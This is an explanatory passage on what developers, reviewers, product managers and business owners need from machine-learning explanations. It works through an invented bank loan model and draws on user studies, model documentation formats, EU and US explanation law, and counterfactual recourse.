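| The bands for working hours are arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

The top result is less impressive because the researchers asked participants directly whether the model would work on current data. Participants noticed the last four problems, all in the data itself, 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

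Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One couldn't explain the spike at 38 but decided it made sense. Another didn't fully understand what SHAP values were but assumed they were reasonable because the tool was popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds considered it ready. Only 5.6% could correctly explain the score axis on the charts of single predictions, and more than half didn't understand it at all. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts.

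Neither part of the study had a comparison group without the tools, so the study can't show whether the tools did harm. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that could show this. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups, who answered five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. One group worked with ordinary code, two saw fixed charts, and two had interactive tools for exploring the model.

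| Group | People | Correct answers | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 25 | 59% | 19.7 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 44% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42% | 4.6 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 22 | 41% | 3.3 |
| Google's What-If Tool (interactive) | 23 | 42% | 4.6 |

The paper's main result is that people with the tools were 17 percentage points less accurate than the group with ordinary code. They got about two in five questions right, compared with three in five for the other group. They also worked four to six times faster.

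Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, which means settling for the first answer that seems good enough. The tool groups often chose a wrong answer that looked obvious on a chart. The researchers had expected interactive tools to make people think harder, but the tool groups did no better than the groups with fixed charts and found the work more tiring. Experience with machine learning didn't prevent satisficing either, although it made people slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked obvious.

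The group with ordinary code also had access to explanations, through code for ranking the inputs, a link to software for explaining single predictions, and optional hints. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with ones that people had to work to get, and can't show that data scientists would do better with none. The hints are unlikely to account for the result, because the interactive groups used slightly more of them and still scored about 17 points lower.

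The setting was also artificial. Everyone received the same $25 gift card however well they did, so they had less reason to spend twenty minutes on a chart than a data scientist whose own model is about to go live at a bank. The size of the effect may not carry over to real projects. But the two studies found the same behaviour, and a missed fault in the data could easily cost a bank more than fifteen minutes of a data scientist's pay.

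Practitioners are more positive. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% said explanation methods had helped their project significantly and another 32% said moderately. But 44% of respondents said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and almost a quarter either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. These positive reports are weak evidence that the explanations helped, since more confident people in the 2024 experiment tended to be less accurate.

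### When explanations contradict each other

Checking one explanation method against another may not be a reliable safeguard, because the methods can disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it.

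The interviewees cared whether LIME and SHAP picked out the same most important inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. They didn't expect the numbers to match, because the two methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into six measures. The simplest, top-k feature agreement, takes the k most important inputs from each explanation and divides the number that appear in both by k.

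The loan refusal illustrates this with k = 2. When the applicant is compared with the average applicant, the two largest contributions come from debt and dependents. The average parent at this invented bank has an income of $56,000, a debt ratio of 29% and two dependents. When the applicant is compared with that parent instead, the contributions are +8 for income, +9 for debt and +4 for dependents, so the top two are debt and income. The lists share one input out of two, so the agreement is 0.5. Both explanations start from a score of 40 and add up to 21 points, and neither contains an error.

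This measure can overstate how much the methods agree when there are few inputs. With three inputs, two lists of two must share at least one, so the agreement can't fall below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues used lists of five for a model with seven inputs, where the lowest possible agreement is 0.6. Their stricter measures, which also compare order and signs, are more informative in such cases.

Researchers applied six explanation methods to models for four datasets. The explanations differed more for a model of German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs, than for a model of criminal defendants, which had seven. Disagreement was severe for a model that sorted news by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top words had the same rank in both explanations. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered, but the results of two methods that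 rank single pixels had almost no correlation.

To find out how people choose, the researchers showed 25 participants (24 according to the paper's introduction) pairs of explanations for the same prediction. About half were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest worked in industry. When the explanations disagreed, participants gave three main kinds of reason for their choice:

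- One method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the right methods for data in tables (23%).

Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky when the aim is to find faults. A data scientist who is sure that dependents hardly matter would pick whichever explanation gives them little weight, and the faulty dependents column would stay in the model.

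The paper also reports that in 86% of responses, people used arbitrary rules or had no idea how to resolve a disagreement. Only 14 people answered this question about daily work, so the figure represents 12 people. However, the larger survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had consistent results. Its respondents chose methods mainly because they were easy to implement or well documented (53%) or popular (47%), and only 29% mentioned rigorous research.

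### Attempts to reduce the disagreement

Sarpong and Commey reply that "which explanation is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because each method answers a different one. In the loan example, "why is this score higher than average?" and "why is it higher than other parents' scores?" have different answers. They propose that anyone who publishes attributions should also report the assumptions behind them, such as the reference and the treatment of missing inputs. This would settle disagreements like the one over parents, but not those between two runs of LIME that differ only in their random numbers.

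Another approach is to look for groups of cases on which the methods agree. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions and correlated inputs, and divides the data into regions where these have little influence. The bank could separate applicants who receive the 6-point penalty from those who don't. Within each group the loan model is linear again, and the methods have no penalty to divide differently.

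Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, penalised a model during training whenever two explanation methods disagreed about its predictions. On housing data, the share of input pairs that the two methods ranked the same way rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, from 56% to 79% for one pair. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

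Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers added meaningless random inputs to see whether the explanations would start to include them. The explanations didn't, and one method ranked such inputs among its top five less often than before. The researchers haven't tested whether people judge these models better. A bank would also have to justify giving up accuracy for more consistent explanations when a readable model might give it exact ones.

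Even a perfect explanation method wouldn't remove all disagreement, because models can reach the same predictions in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that agree on their predictions can still differ in their attributions, depending on the type of model. This matters when data scientists compare rival models, because if the bank replaced one type with another, the reasons for its refusals could change even though the same people were refused.

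### Tools for builders of language models

People who build language models face the same kind of decision, but with far more places to look. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) reports on interviews with practitioners who work with neural networks. Many still debug by hand, printing intermediate results, reading logs and running small tests. One had written scripts that record the details of every failure in a table, and another preferred to have ChatGPT write the code.

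*Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025) surveys more specialised tools. Some trace a model's behaviour back to examples in its training data, which could help a builder decide what data to remove. Others let a builder change a word in the input, or the strength of the model's internal connections between words, and watch the output change. These tools often require a lot of programming. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts several of them behind a chat window, where a language model passes each question to a suitable tool and explains the result. That makes the tools easier to use, but in the 2024 experiment people who found their tools easier also put in less effort, so it would be worth testing whether builders find more faults with the chat window.

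The most ambitious approach is to find the part of the model that causes a bad output, then alter that part or retrain the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that this only works if claims about a model's internals are falsifiable. If a builder claims that one component makes a model associate doctors with men, switching that component off should change the pronouns it uses for doctors. If the pronouns don't change, the claim is wrong. Such a test would have been useful in the census experiments, where people made up reasons for whatever the charts showed.

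Many researchers look for these components with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many simpler features. There are too many for people to inspect, so researchers have language models describe the features and grade the descriptions. Either step can go wrong, and a single overall grade doesn't show which one did. *DECODE* (2026) presents a visual tool for finding where the process failed. Its developers tried it out on 16,384 features with three experts, too few to show how well it would work for others. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at changing a model's behaviour, so a convincing description of a feature may not lead to a repair.

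Most of these methods need direct access to a model's weights. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that companies often keep the weights of the most powerful models private, even though worries about those models motivate much of the research. A team that rents such a model can still change the instructions and documents it gives the model, as well as its own software, and then test whether the fault is gone.

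## What product managers and reviewers need before release

Once data scientists have fixed the faults they can find, someone has to decide whether the model is good enough to use. At the bank, the product manager checks it against the requirements for the online loan application, and the model validator in the risk department has to approve it. They can release the model, reject it, or restrict it, for example by using it only for small loans or sending borderline applications to a credit analyst.

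The release decision affects everyone who will apply for a loan, so explaining one person's score does little to inform it. The product manager and the validator need to know how often the model is wrong and who its mistakes harm. They also need to know where the data came from, what the model can't do and which rules apply.

### Choosing a cut-off for the loan model

Suppose the bank tests the loan model on 1,000 past applicants. It lent to all of them, so it knows who repaid. It earned $300 on each repaid loan and lost $4,000 on each default. The product manager wants to compare the planned cut-off score of 50 with a stricter one of 45.

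| | Cut-off of 50 | Cut-off of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 700 | 620 |
| Loans repaid | 665 | 598 |
| Defaults | 35 | 22 |
| Earned on repaid loans | $199,500 | $179,400 |
| Lost on defaults | $140,000 | $88,000 |
| Profit | $59,500 | $91,400 |

The stricter cut-off earns the bank $31,900 more by turning away another 80 people, of whom 13 defaulted and 67 repaid. One default cancels out the earnings from more than 13 repaid loans, so lending to a group makes money only if fewer than about 7% of its members default. Among these 80 people, 16% did. The stricter cut-off would still have been slightly more profitable if only six of them had defaulted.

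Profit alone isn't enough to choose between the two cut-offs, because applicants bear some of the harm from the bank's errors. When the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses $300 and that person goes without the loan. The stricter cut-off refuses about five such people for every default it prevents. The table also leaves out any future business from these customers. If that business had been worth another $476 for each of the 67, the two cut-offs would have been equally profitable.

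The bank could instead approve everyone below 45 and send the 80 borderline applications to a credit analyst. Even an analyst who never made a mistake could add only $20,100 to the profit, by approving the 67 applicants who would repay. That is about $251 per application reviewed, so the bank would lose money on the reviews if they cost more than that on average.

An explanation of a single refusal doesn't contain this information. The refused applicant's score of 61 is too high for either cut-off, and the attributions of +5, +8 and +8 are the same under either one, so they could be perfectly faithful to the model even if the bank was using the wrong cut-off. The model's formula doesn't contain the information either, because it includes no defaults or dollar amounts.

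A real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so test results based on past loans leave out many of the riskier applicants. The validator should ask how the bank chose the 1,000 people as well as how the model performed on them.

### The facts behind the decision

Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, who have experience of machine-learning projects at the European Central Bank, reached a similar view in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems of the European Central Bank* (2021). They separate the managers who decide whether to adopt a model from the experts who work with its results. The managers need overall information about the model, such as how much time or money it would save, how likely errors are and what damage those errors could do to the organisation's work and reputation. They don't need to understand the model's individual decisions,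 but they may also need evidence that it doesn't discriminate.

These managers do have one reason to care about explanations of single decisions, which is to make sure their staff can get them. The product manager at the bank doesn't have to study the refused applicant's attributions, but should check that the loan officer will see a useful explanation on the screen. Mougan and colleagues suspect from their own projects that explanations for managers are among the hardest problems in the field, but they didn't test this with managers elsewhere.

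Information about the data matters because a model may be developed in one setting and used in another. A researcher whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that her team first described a ready-made model and its training data, then discussed the client's own data and problem. Another interviewee pointed out that clients had collected their data to run their business, not for machine learning. This could explain the blanks in the bank's dependents column.

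Teams also discuss rules early. In the projects that Dhanorkar's team studied, the client's lawyers set out privacy requirements, and developers turned them into filters that hide personal data. Developers and product managers then went through the filters with the client to check that they met the requirements. A reviewer can therefore approve specific filters instead of relying on a general assurance that the model respects privacy.

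Before building a model, some banks work with their compliance team to write a document that has to justify the model as well as its inputs. A data engineer at a major bank told Hong and colleagues that this "model white paper" must convince the model risk officer that there is a good reason for the model and that it won't introduce bias. It also identifies the people the model will affect. Writing it together made the compliance team easier to convince at the approval stage. Doing this work first is sensible because removing the number of dependents from the loan model is easy before training and much harder after the product manager has designed the application form around it.

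Reviewers also have to decide how far to rely on test results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues distinguish an audit, which mostly examines what a finished system does, from assurance, which also examines how people built it. The table of cut-offs is evidence of what the loan model does. To find out whether anyone checked the blanks in the dependents column, reviewers need to look at how the team worked, because good test results can't show this if the test data have the same blanks.

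Kim and colleagues' assurance process is for assessors from outside the project. The assessor first establishes who is responsible for what at each stage, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects. The assessor then interviews these people with questions for each role, rates the project against a list of good practices and writes a report recommending changes. The researchers tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing support, and asked six experts for their opinion. The process revealed problems specific to each system, but because the researchers were applying their own method, the trial doesn't show how well other assessors would do with it.

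### Model cards and FactSheets

Most of these facts come from different people, and a reviewer may arrive long after they have moved on to other projects. Documentation is meant to solve this problem. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed one of the best-known formats, the model card, in 2019. It is a short document that accompanies a trained model, with nine sections. A card for the loan model might look like this:

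| Section | Possible entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Model details | Adds up weighted income, debt ratio and dependents; version, date and a person to contact |
| Intended use | Personal loans to employees; unsuitable for mortgages or business loans |
| Factors | Results may differ for self-employed people and for large families |
| Metrics | Defaults among approved applicants: 5% with a cut-off of 50, 3.5% with a cut-off of 45 |
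| Evaluation data | 1,000 past applicants, all of whom received a loan |
| Training data | Earlier loans; someone filled blanks in the dependents column with a 3 |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group separately and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Counting dependents makes it harder for parents to borrow |
| Caveats and recommendations | Test again if average income changes |

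In the metrics section, developers also give the cut-off and explain why they chose it. A validator could learn from this card that the model hasn't been tested on self-employed people and restrict the model's use accordingly, but the card would be of little use to the refused applicant.

A model's developers usually write its model card. They know the most about the model, which makes this convenient, but they are also describing the weaknesses of their own work. They can't mention problems they don't know about, such as the blanks in the dependents column.

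AI FactSheets, IBM's format, have no fixed list of fields, though common ones cover the model's purpose, its training data, its performance, checks for bias and the conditions in which it works well or badly. Under the methodology that IBM researchers published in 2020, a team first asks future readers what they need to know and colleagues what facts they can supply. It then drafts a template, fills it in for a real model and tests the result on readers.

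Each person involved fills in their own part of a FactSheet as the project goes on, so the validator's findings don't have to pass through the data scientist. But each person may assume somebody else will fill in the awkward parts.

There is much less evidence on whether anyone reads these documents, and a completed model card doesn't show that anyone has. People do want the information. The design of the model was the most common request in Balayn's interviews, but people may prefer to ask a colleague about it. Kim and colleagues list model cards among tools that teams often find difficult to apply to real cases, which is partly why their own process relies on interviews.

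A team could test a model card with little effort by giving it to the validator and asking whether the model is suitable for a self-employed applicant. To find out whether cards improve decisions, researchers would have to give two groups of reviewers the same faulty model, provide a card to only one group, and compare how many faults each group caught. The experiments on data scientists suggest that this comparison would be worth running, because participants were confident about charts they had misread.

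### The product manager as translator

A product manager has to understand the model well enough to judge it, then explain it to people who know even less about machine learning. One product manager in Dhanorkar's study described a "brutal, steep learning curve" before he could hold a proper conversation with the researchers on his team. He and others also had to answer clients who asked whether the model was safe to use.

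Dhanorkar and colleagues found that teams sometimes deliberately withheld information from their own members. One researcher thought product teams needed only the general concepts behind a model and its accuracy. Another said that such gaps could make colleagues feel a loss of control, which made explainable models harder to support and maintain. A designer demonstrating a tool she was working on said she didn't know how part of it worked, so she was unsure what to include in the interface.

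Withholding information before a release decision is risky. A product manager who received only an outline of the loan model and its accuracy couldn't have drawn up the table of cut-offs, and wouldn't have known about the 67 people who would have repaid.

Data scientists may also leave things out without meaning to. Interviewees told Hong and colleagues about a "curse of knowledge", meaning that people who know a subject well find it hard to tell what others don't know. Even when interviewees knew what they needed to explain, they had trouble deciding how, and charts didn't always help. At the bank, a data scientist might not think to say that the +8 for debt is relative to the average applicant, and the product manager might think it is relative to the cut-off.

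Examples are one way to avoid this problem. The researcher who replaced her equations with examples gave medical experts something they could check against their own knowledge. A strategist at the same company said that if the team had to teach doctors AI for a system to work, "we've lost the battle", but he still thought somebody had to understand the model and be able to explain it to a doctor who asked. For the loan model, a product manager could show two applicants who differ only in their debt ratio, where the one at 26% gets the loan and the one at 38% doesn't. But whoever picks the examples also decides what the audience learns. This pair would show how debt affects the score, but not how having children does.

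Business users seem to struggle with charts from explanation software. A product manager told Dhanorkar's team that business users found a LIME chart confusing because its percentages didn't add up to the model's confidence in its output. The users asked for a short text instead. The figures didn't have to match, because LIME's weights come from a separate, simplified model. A text would have removed the confusing numbers, but the users still wouldn't have known that the explanation was an approximation.

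*Trade-offs in Financial AI* includes a similar case from a bank. A developer who also managed the project showed the business team SHAP charts of a credit model. The team was used to regression coefficients, which give each input one fixed weight, and couldn't follow the charts. He made what he called a "translation layer" by hand, sorting the inputs into those that raised the score steadily, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect.

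Without the 6-point penalty for a low income combined with high debt, the loan model's debt ratio would belong to the first group and income to the second. The penalty would move both inputs into the third group, so the business team would learn only that their effect was complicated. Since the penalty could decide whether someone gets a loan, the product manager would need to explain it separately.

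Another manager in the same study used language models to put Shapley values into everyday language. A different interviewee insisted on constant manual checks, because a language model's explanation can read well and have little to do with the actual input. A product manager may not be able to do these checks alone, because noticing an error in the text requires being able to read the original values.

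People also disagree about how many numbers to present. A researcher in Dhanorkar's study said that some meetings were only about precision, the share of the cases a model picks out that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct cases that it finds. A product manager preferred to leave out performance figures because they could make people uncomfortable. Leaving them out before a release decision would be a mistake, because the error rates are the main evidence, though it might be reasonable in a first conversation with a client.

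### What people in finance put first

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* asked 20 interviewees to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance when deploying AI, and to explain their order. Seven were technical project managers, a role close to product manager, and two acted as internal regulators.

The researchers conclude that nobody will approve a system that gets its facts wrong or breaks the rules, however clear its explanations are. Once a system meets those requirements, ease of understanding determines whether people use it. The developer with the translation layer said that if he couldn't communicate what he was doing, "no one will consume it". Some interviewees would even accept a less accurate model if they could explain it. This fits the main conclusion if there is a minimum acceptable accuracy and people are willing to give up accuracy above that level.

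"Accuracy" meant different things to different people. For credit models, it meant few wrong predictions and stable results from quarter to quarter, while for assistants built on language models, it meant that an answer came from the source documents. A product manager who asks for an accurate system without defining accuracy could therefore get a good result on the wrong test.

A consultant who certifies AI systems said that compliance was a barrier to entry and that a financial company would not get approval without explainability. Two project managers at one bank believed that European banking authorities don't allow opaque models in decision-making at all. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its data protection law contains such a ban, but a product manager who expects a refusal may never propose an opaque model.

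The translation-layer case happened in Asia, where interviewees described regulation as lighter. The bank chose people for credit cards using an opaque model with unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to its app. Its card business grew by 40%. The researchers present this as an exception to the rule that compliance comes first, though the interviewee also said the bank had stayed within its risk limits.

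Cost and speed generally mattered less, but they could still stop a project. One interviewee said that nobody would use a model that took an hour to answer. Another explained that finding counterfactual explanations for a large model requires a search that takes a lot of computation. During development, a team could run a calculation overnight. A product manager therefore has to check whether an explanation that worked in testing can be produced quickly enough for a waiting customer.

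The conclusion about compliance is hard to test with these rankings. The researchers treat a high rank as a sign that compliance is essential, but when people ranked it low, the researchers accepted their explanation that it was a given and needed no further attention. That explanation may well be true, but accepting it means no ranking could have counted against the conclusion. The researchers used the rankings mainly to start a discussion and didn't analyse them statistically. It would be more revealing to ask people which of two models they would approve, one more accurate and the other easier to explain.

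The sample also limits the findings. Most interviewees worked in Europe, where the rules are strict, and four of the 20 came from the same bank. Only two were internal regulators, so the study contains far more about how people prepare for review than about how reviewers decide.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to explain differ by recipient. The table shows the position in early December 2026 for a bank that uses a credit model.

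| Rule | Who explains | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The company that supplies the model | The company that uses it | Applies to credit models from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The company that uses the model | The affected person | General start date was 2 August 2026, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The company responsible for an automated decision | The affected person | In force since 2018 |
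| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The refused applicant | In force |
| US guidance on model risk | Model developers | The bank's validators and managers | Published in April 2026; not binding |

The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists credit systems among them. Article 13 requires the supplier to make such a system clear enough for its users to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. A model card contains much the same facts, and a product manager needs them when buying a model from another company.

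This duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The requirements for credit models now start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the first standard, which covers how companies manage quality, came out that month and that the rest are still in development.

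Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that significantly affects them (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The company using the system has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The bank would have to tell the applicant that a model produced the score, how the bank used it and what mattered most in the refusal, but the applicant would have no right to see the table of cut-offs.

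It isn't clear whether applicants can use this right yet. The amended list of start dates, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, doesn't postpone Article 86, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. If the right does apply from August 2026, a bank that bought its model may have to explain refusals for 16 months before its supplier has to provide the necessary information. A careful product manager would write that requirement into the purchase contract.

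Applicants in the EU are already entitled under the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions with serious effects. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, but the EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of the argument. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an explanation, in terms they can understand, of the procedure and principles behind their result. A complicated formula doesn't meet this requirement, but a counterfactual explanation of how different personal data would have changed the outcome may.

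Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and AlgoSoc argues in a commentary that this may limit its practical effect. It adds most when a person makes the final decision with help from a model, because these decisions may fall outside the GDPR. But the 2023 ruling brings many decisions with some human involvement under the GDPR, so Article 86 seems likely to have limited effect on loans. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for a higher standard in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which is that an explanation has to let people challenge the decision. To do that, the refused applicant would at least need to see the income, debt ratio and number of dependents that the bank had on file.

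In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal. Telling people that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Before release, the product manager therefore needs to check that the loan software produces usable reasons for every refusal.

US bank regulators have also published guidance about explanations inside the bank. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends that banks have a model examined by experts who are independent of its developers and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made, normally before the model is first used. If the bank can't wait, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting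 its use or monitoring it more closely.

The validators' work includes checking the model's design and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, as in the cut-off example. When the theory behind a model is hard to assess, they can use explanation methods or compare the model with others. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

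The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. US validators therefore have fewer detailed instructions than a year ago.

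The loan model would fall under the new guidance because data scientists used statistical methods to fit its formula to past loans. The guidance excludes generative AI, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider too new and fast-changing. If the bank used a language model to turn the +5, +8 and +8 into a letter to the applicant, the guidance would cover the score but not the software that wrote the letter. The agencies leave the controls on such software to each bank's risk management.

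## What business owners need in order to act on a model's output

After release, the head of lending is accountable for how the loan model affects the number of loans the bank makes, the number of good customers it loses and the number of borrowers who default. An explanation can help if it identifies something the bank or its customers can change. Dhanorkar and colleagues named this property "business actionability" to distinguish it from the help data scientists want in improving a model.

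### Factors that a business can change

The idea comes largely from a data scientist whose clients often asked whether the input in an explanation was "something I can change in my business". If it wasn't, they didn't see how knowing about it helped them. In the refused applicant's attributions, dependents and debt each added 8 points to the score. The bank could offer to refinance the debt, but it can do nothing about the dependents.

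A company in the study by Bhatt and colleagues explained credit decisions by giving each input a percentage. Such an explanation might attribute 55% of a decision to age, which gives neither the bank nor the customer anything to change.

Compound variables, which combine several inputs into one, cause a different problem. A product manager told Dhanorkar's team that users found them very hard to understand because they didn't correspond to anything in the business. Suppose the bank's data scientist multiplied the debt ratio by the number of dependents, divided the result by income and called it a strain index. The refused applicant would have an index of 2.85, against 0.6 for the average applicant. The head of lending could see that 2.85 is high, but not whether to talk to the customer about debt or income. The researchers suggest asking domain experts, while preparing the data, which inputs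 belong together and which people can change.

The form of an explanation matters too. The business users who found a LIME chart confusing wanted a text summary. A designer at the same company said that such people weren't stupid, but cared about numbers only as they related to the business problem. For the head of lending, a summary might state that the score was 11 points above the limit and that debt repayments take $15,200 of the applicant's $40,000 income, which is more useful to a lender than "+8".

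### Sales staff, doctors and executives

People who deal with customers are the most eager for explanations they can act on. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that the bank's representatives had a strong interest in granting more loans, so they always wanted to know how a refusal could become an approval. Another interviewee in finance said that sales staff were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was, and that it could become a business problem if nobody could explain the refusal to them.

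Sales staff and the head of lending have slightly different interests. A representative whose bonus depends on the number of loans benefits from anything that lowers a customer's risk score, even if it doesn't make the customer more likely to repay, while the head of lending is also responsible for defaults.

Doctors made a similar request. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong's team that a ranking of 200 inputs was no use to a doctor, and neither was a top-ten list the doctor couldn't act on. It took several discussions to choose inputs that the doctors considered relevant and could act on.

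Some executives may not want to act on explanations. Bhatt and colleagues found that executives considered explainability necessary for meeting their organisation's AI principles. One research scientist felt that it was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and the researchers add that it sometimes became a checkbox. This is one employee's view of senior colleagues, so we can't tell from it how common the attitude is. A head of lending could check whether explanations are being used by asking staff what they have done differently because of one. If nobody can give an example, the bank is probably producing explanations only to meet a requirement.

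### Finding the smallest change

Counterfactual explanations are the usual method for turning a refusal into advice. Bhatt and colleagues describe the calculation as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the applicant's data, c is an altered version of it, and f is the model's decision. The distance d measures how much x and c differ. The software searches for the c closest to x that gets the opposite decision. A data scientist can let the search change only certain inputs.

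Research on giving people such advice, known as algorithmic recourse, adds further conditions. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) replaces distance with a measure of the effort a change would take. The software then looks for the action that changes the decision with the least effort, provided that the person can take it and the result resembles the data of real people.

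The refused applicant's score of 61 has to fall by more than 11 points. Several changes would do this:

| Change | New score | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| No dependents instead of three | 49 | Nothing the applicant can do |
| Debt ratio below 27% | Below 50 | Cutting repayments by more than $4,400 a year |
| Income above $62,000 | Below 50 | A pay rise of more than 55% |
| Income of $48,000 and debt ratio of 30% | 49 | A smaller change to each |

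A careless choice of distance produces absurd advice. If one dependent, one percentage point of debt and $1,000 of income each count as one unit, the smallest change is having no dependents, at 3 units, compared with just over 11 for debt and 22 for income. Holding dependents fixed rules out that advice and makes reducing debt the smallest change. But if the data scientist had measured income in units of $10,000, the pay rise would count as only 2.2 units and would be the smallest change instead. The distance has to reflect how hard each change is, and the model's training data contain no information about that.

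People may not care much about the size of the change they are advised to make. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) tested this with 362 participants, who were no more likely to accept advice that required a smaller change. Their willingness to act was highest for the very smallest change but otherwise stayed about the same.

Another option, proposed by Budde and colleagues, is to have applicants first mark the inputs they can't change and rank the others by difficulty. A single parent of three might rule out earning more, for example. In their experiments on datasets, ruling out inputs often made the advice less realistic or left no advice that would work. Rankings caused fewer problems, but the software still sometimes recommended the change the person liked least. If the refused applicant could change neither income nor debt, the bank would have no useful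 advice to give, and would do better to say so than to print the nearest counterfactual.

### How the advice goes wrong

Even with dependents held fixed, the software can recommend something unrealistic, such as the 55% pay rise. Bhatt and colleagues describe a company that was developing counterfactuals to help people correct errors in their applications to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The company used the training data to steer the search towards realistic changes and let domain experts set limits. At the bank, a credit analyst could limit the size of the pay rise the software recommends. Correcting a form is much easier than earning more, so counterfactuals may suit Medicare applications better than lending.

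Linked inputs are harder to handle. The table treats income and debt ratio as separate, but the debt ratio is yearly repayments divided by income. If the applicant earned $49,000 and still repaid $15,200 a year, the ratio would fall to 31% and the score would be about 49.5. A pay rise of $9,000 would be enough, not the $22,000 in the table, and an applicant who was given the higher figure might give up.

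Improving one input can also make another worse. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a mortgage applicant who changes jobs to earn more, then doesn't qualify because she hasn't been in the new job long enough. Good advice would have included what not to change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites an argument by Karimi and colleagues that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to but not how to get there. To work out how, the bank needs a causal model, an account of which inputs affect which others. Such a model is simple for income and debt ratio, but a real credit model has many more inputs, and perhaps nobody knows how they are all connected.

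Advice can also change the prediction without changing the risk. The refused applicant could borrow from a relative to pay off a bank loan. The debt ratio on the form would fall below 27%, but the applicant would owe as much as before. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) uses a mathematical model of applicants and institutions, and finds that advice can encourage people to make real improvements. However, the model assumes that institutions giving advice can also detect cheating, so the result is of little use to a bank that can't.

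Honest applicants who do just enough to be approved may still be a poor risk. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), a study of why lenders might withhold advice, cites a finding by Fokkema and colleagues that advice moves people into a range where outcomes are less certain, which leads to more mistakes. In the bank's own test, 16% of borrowers with scores between 45 and 50 defaulted, more than twice the break-even rate. Applicants who have worked to reduce their debts might do better, but the bank has no data on them yet. It could advise people to aim for a score below 45, though the refused applicant would then need a debt ratio below 22%.

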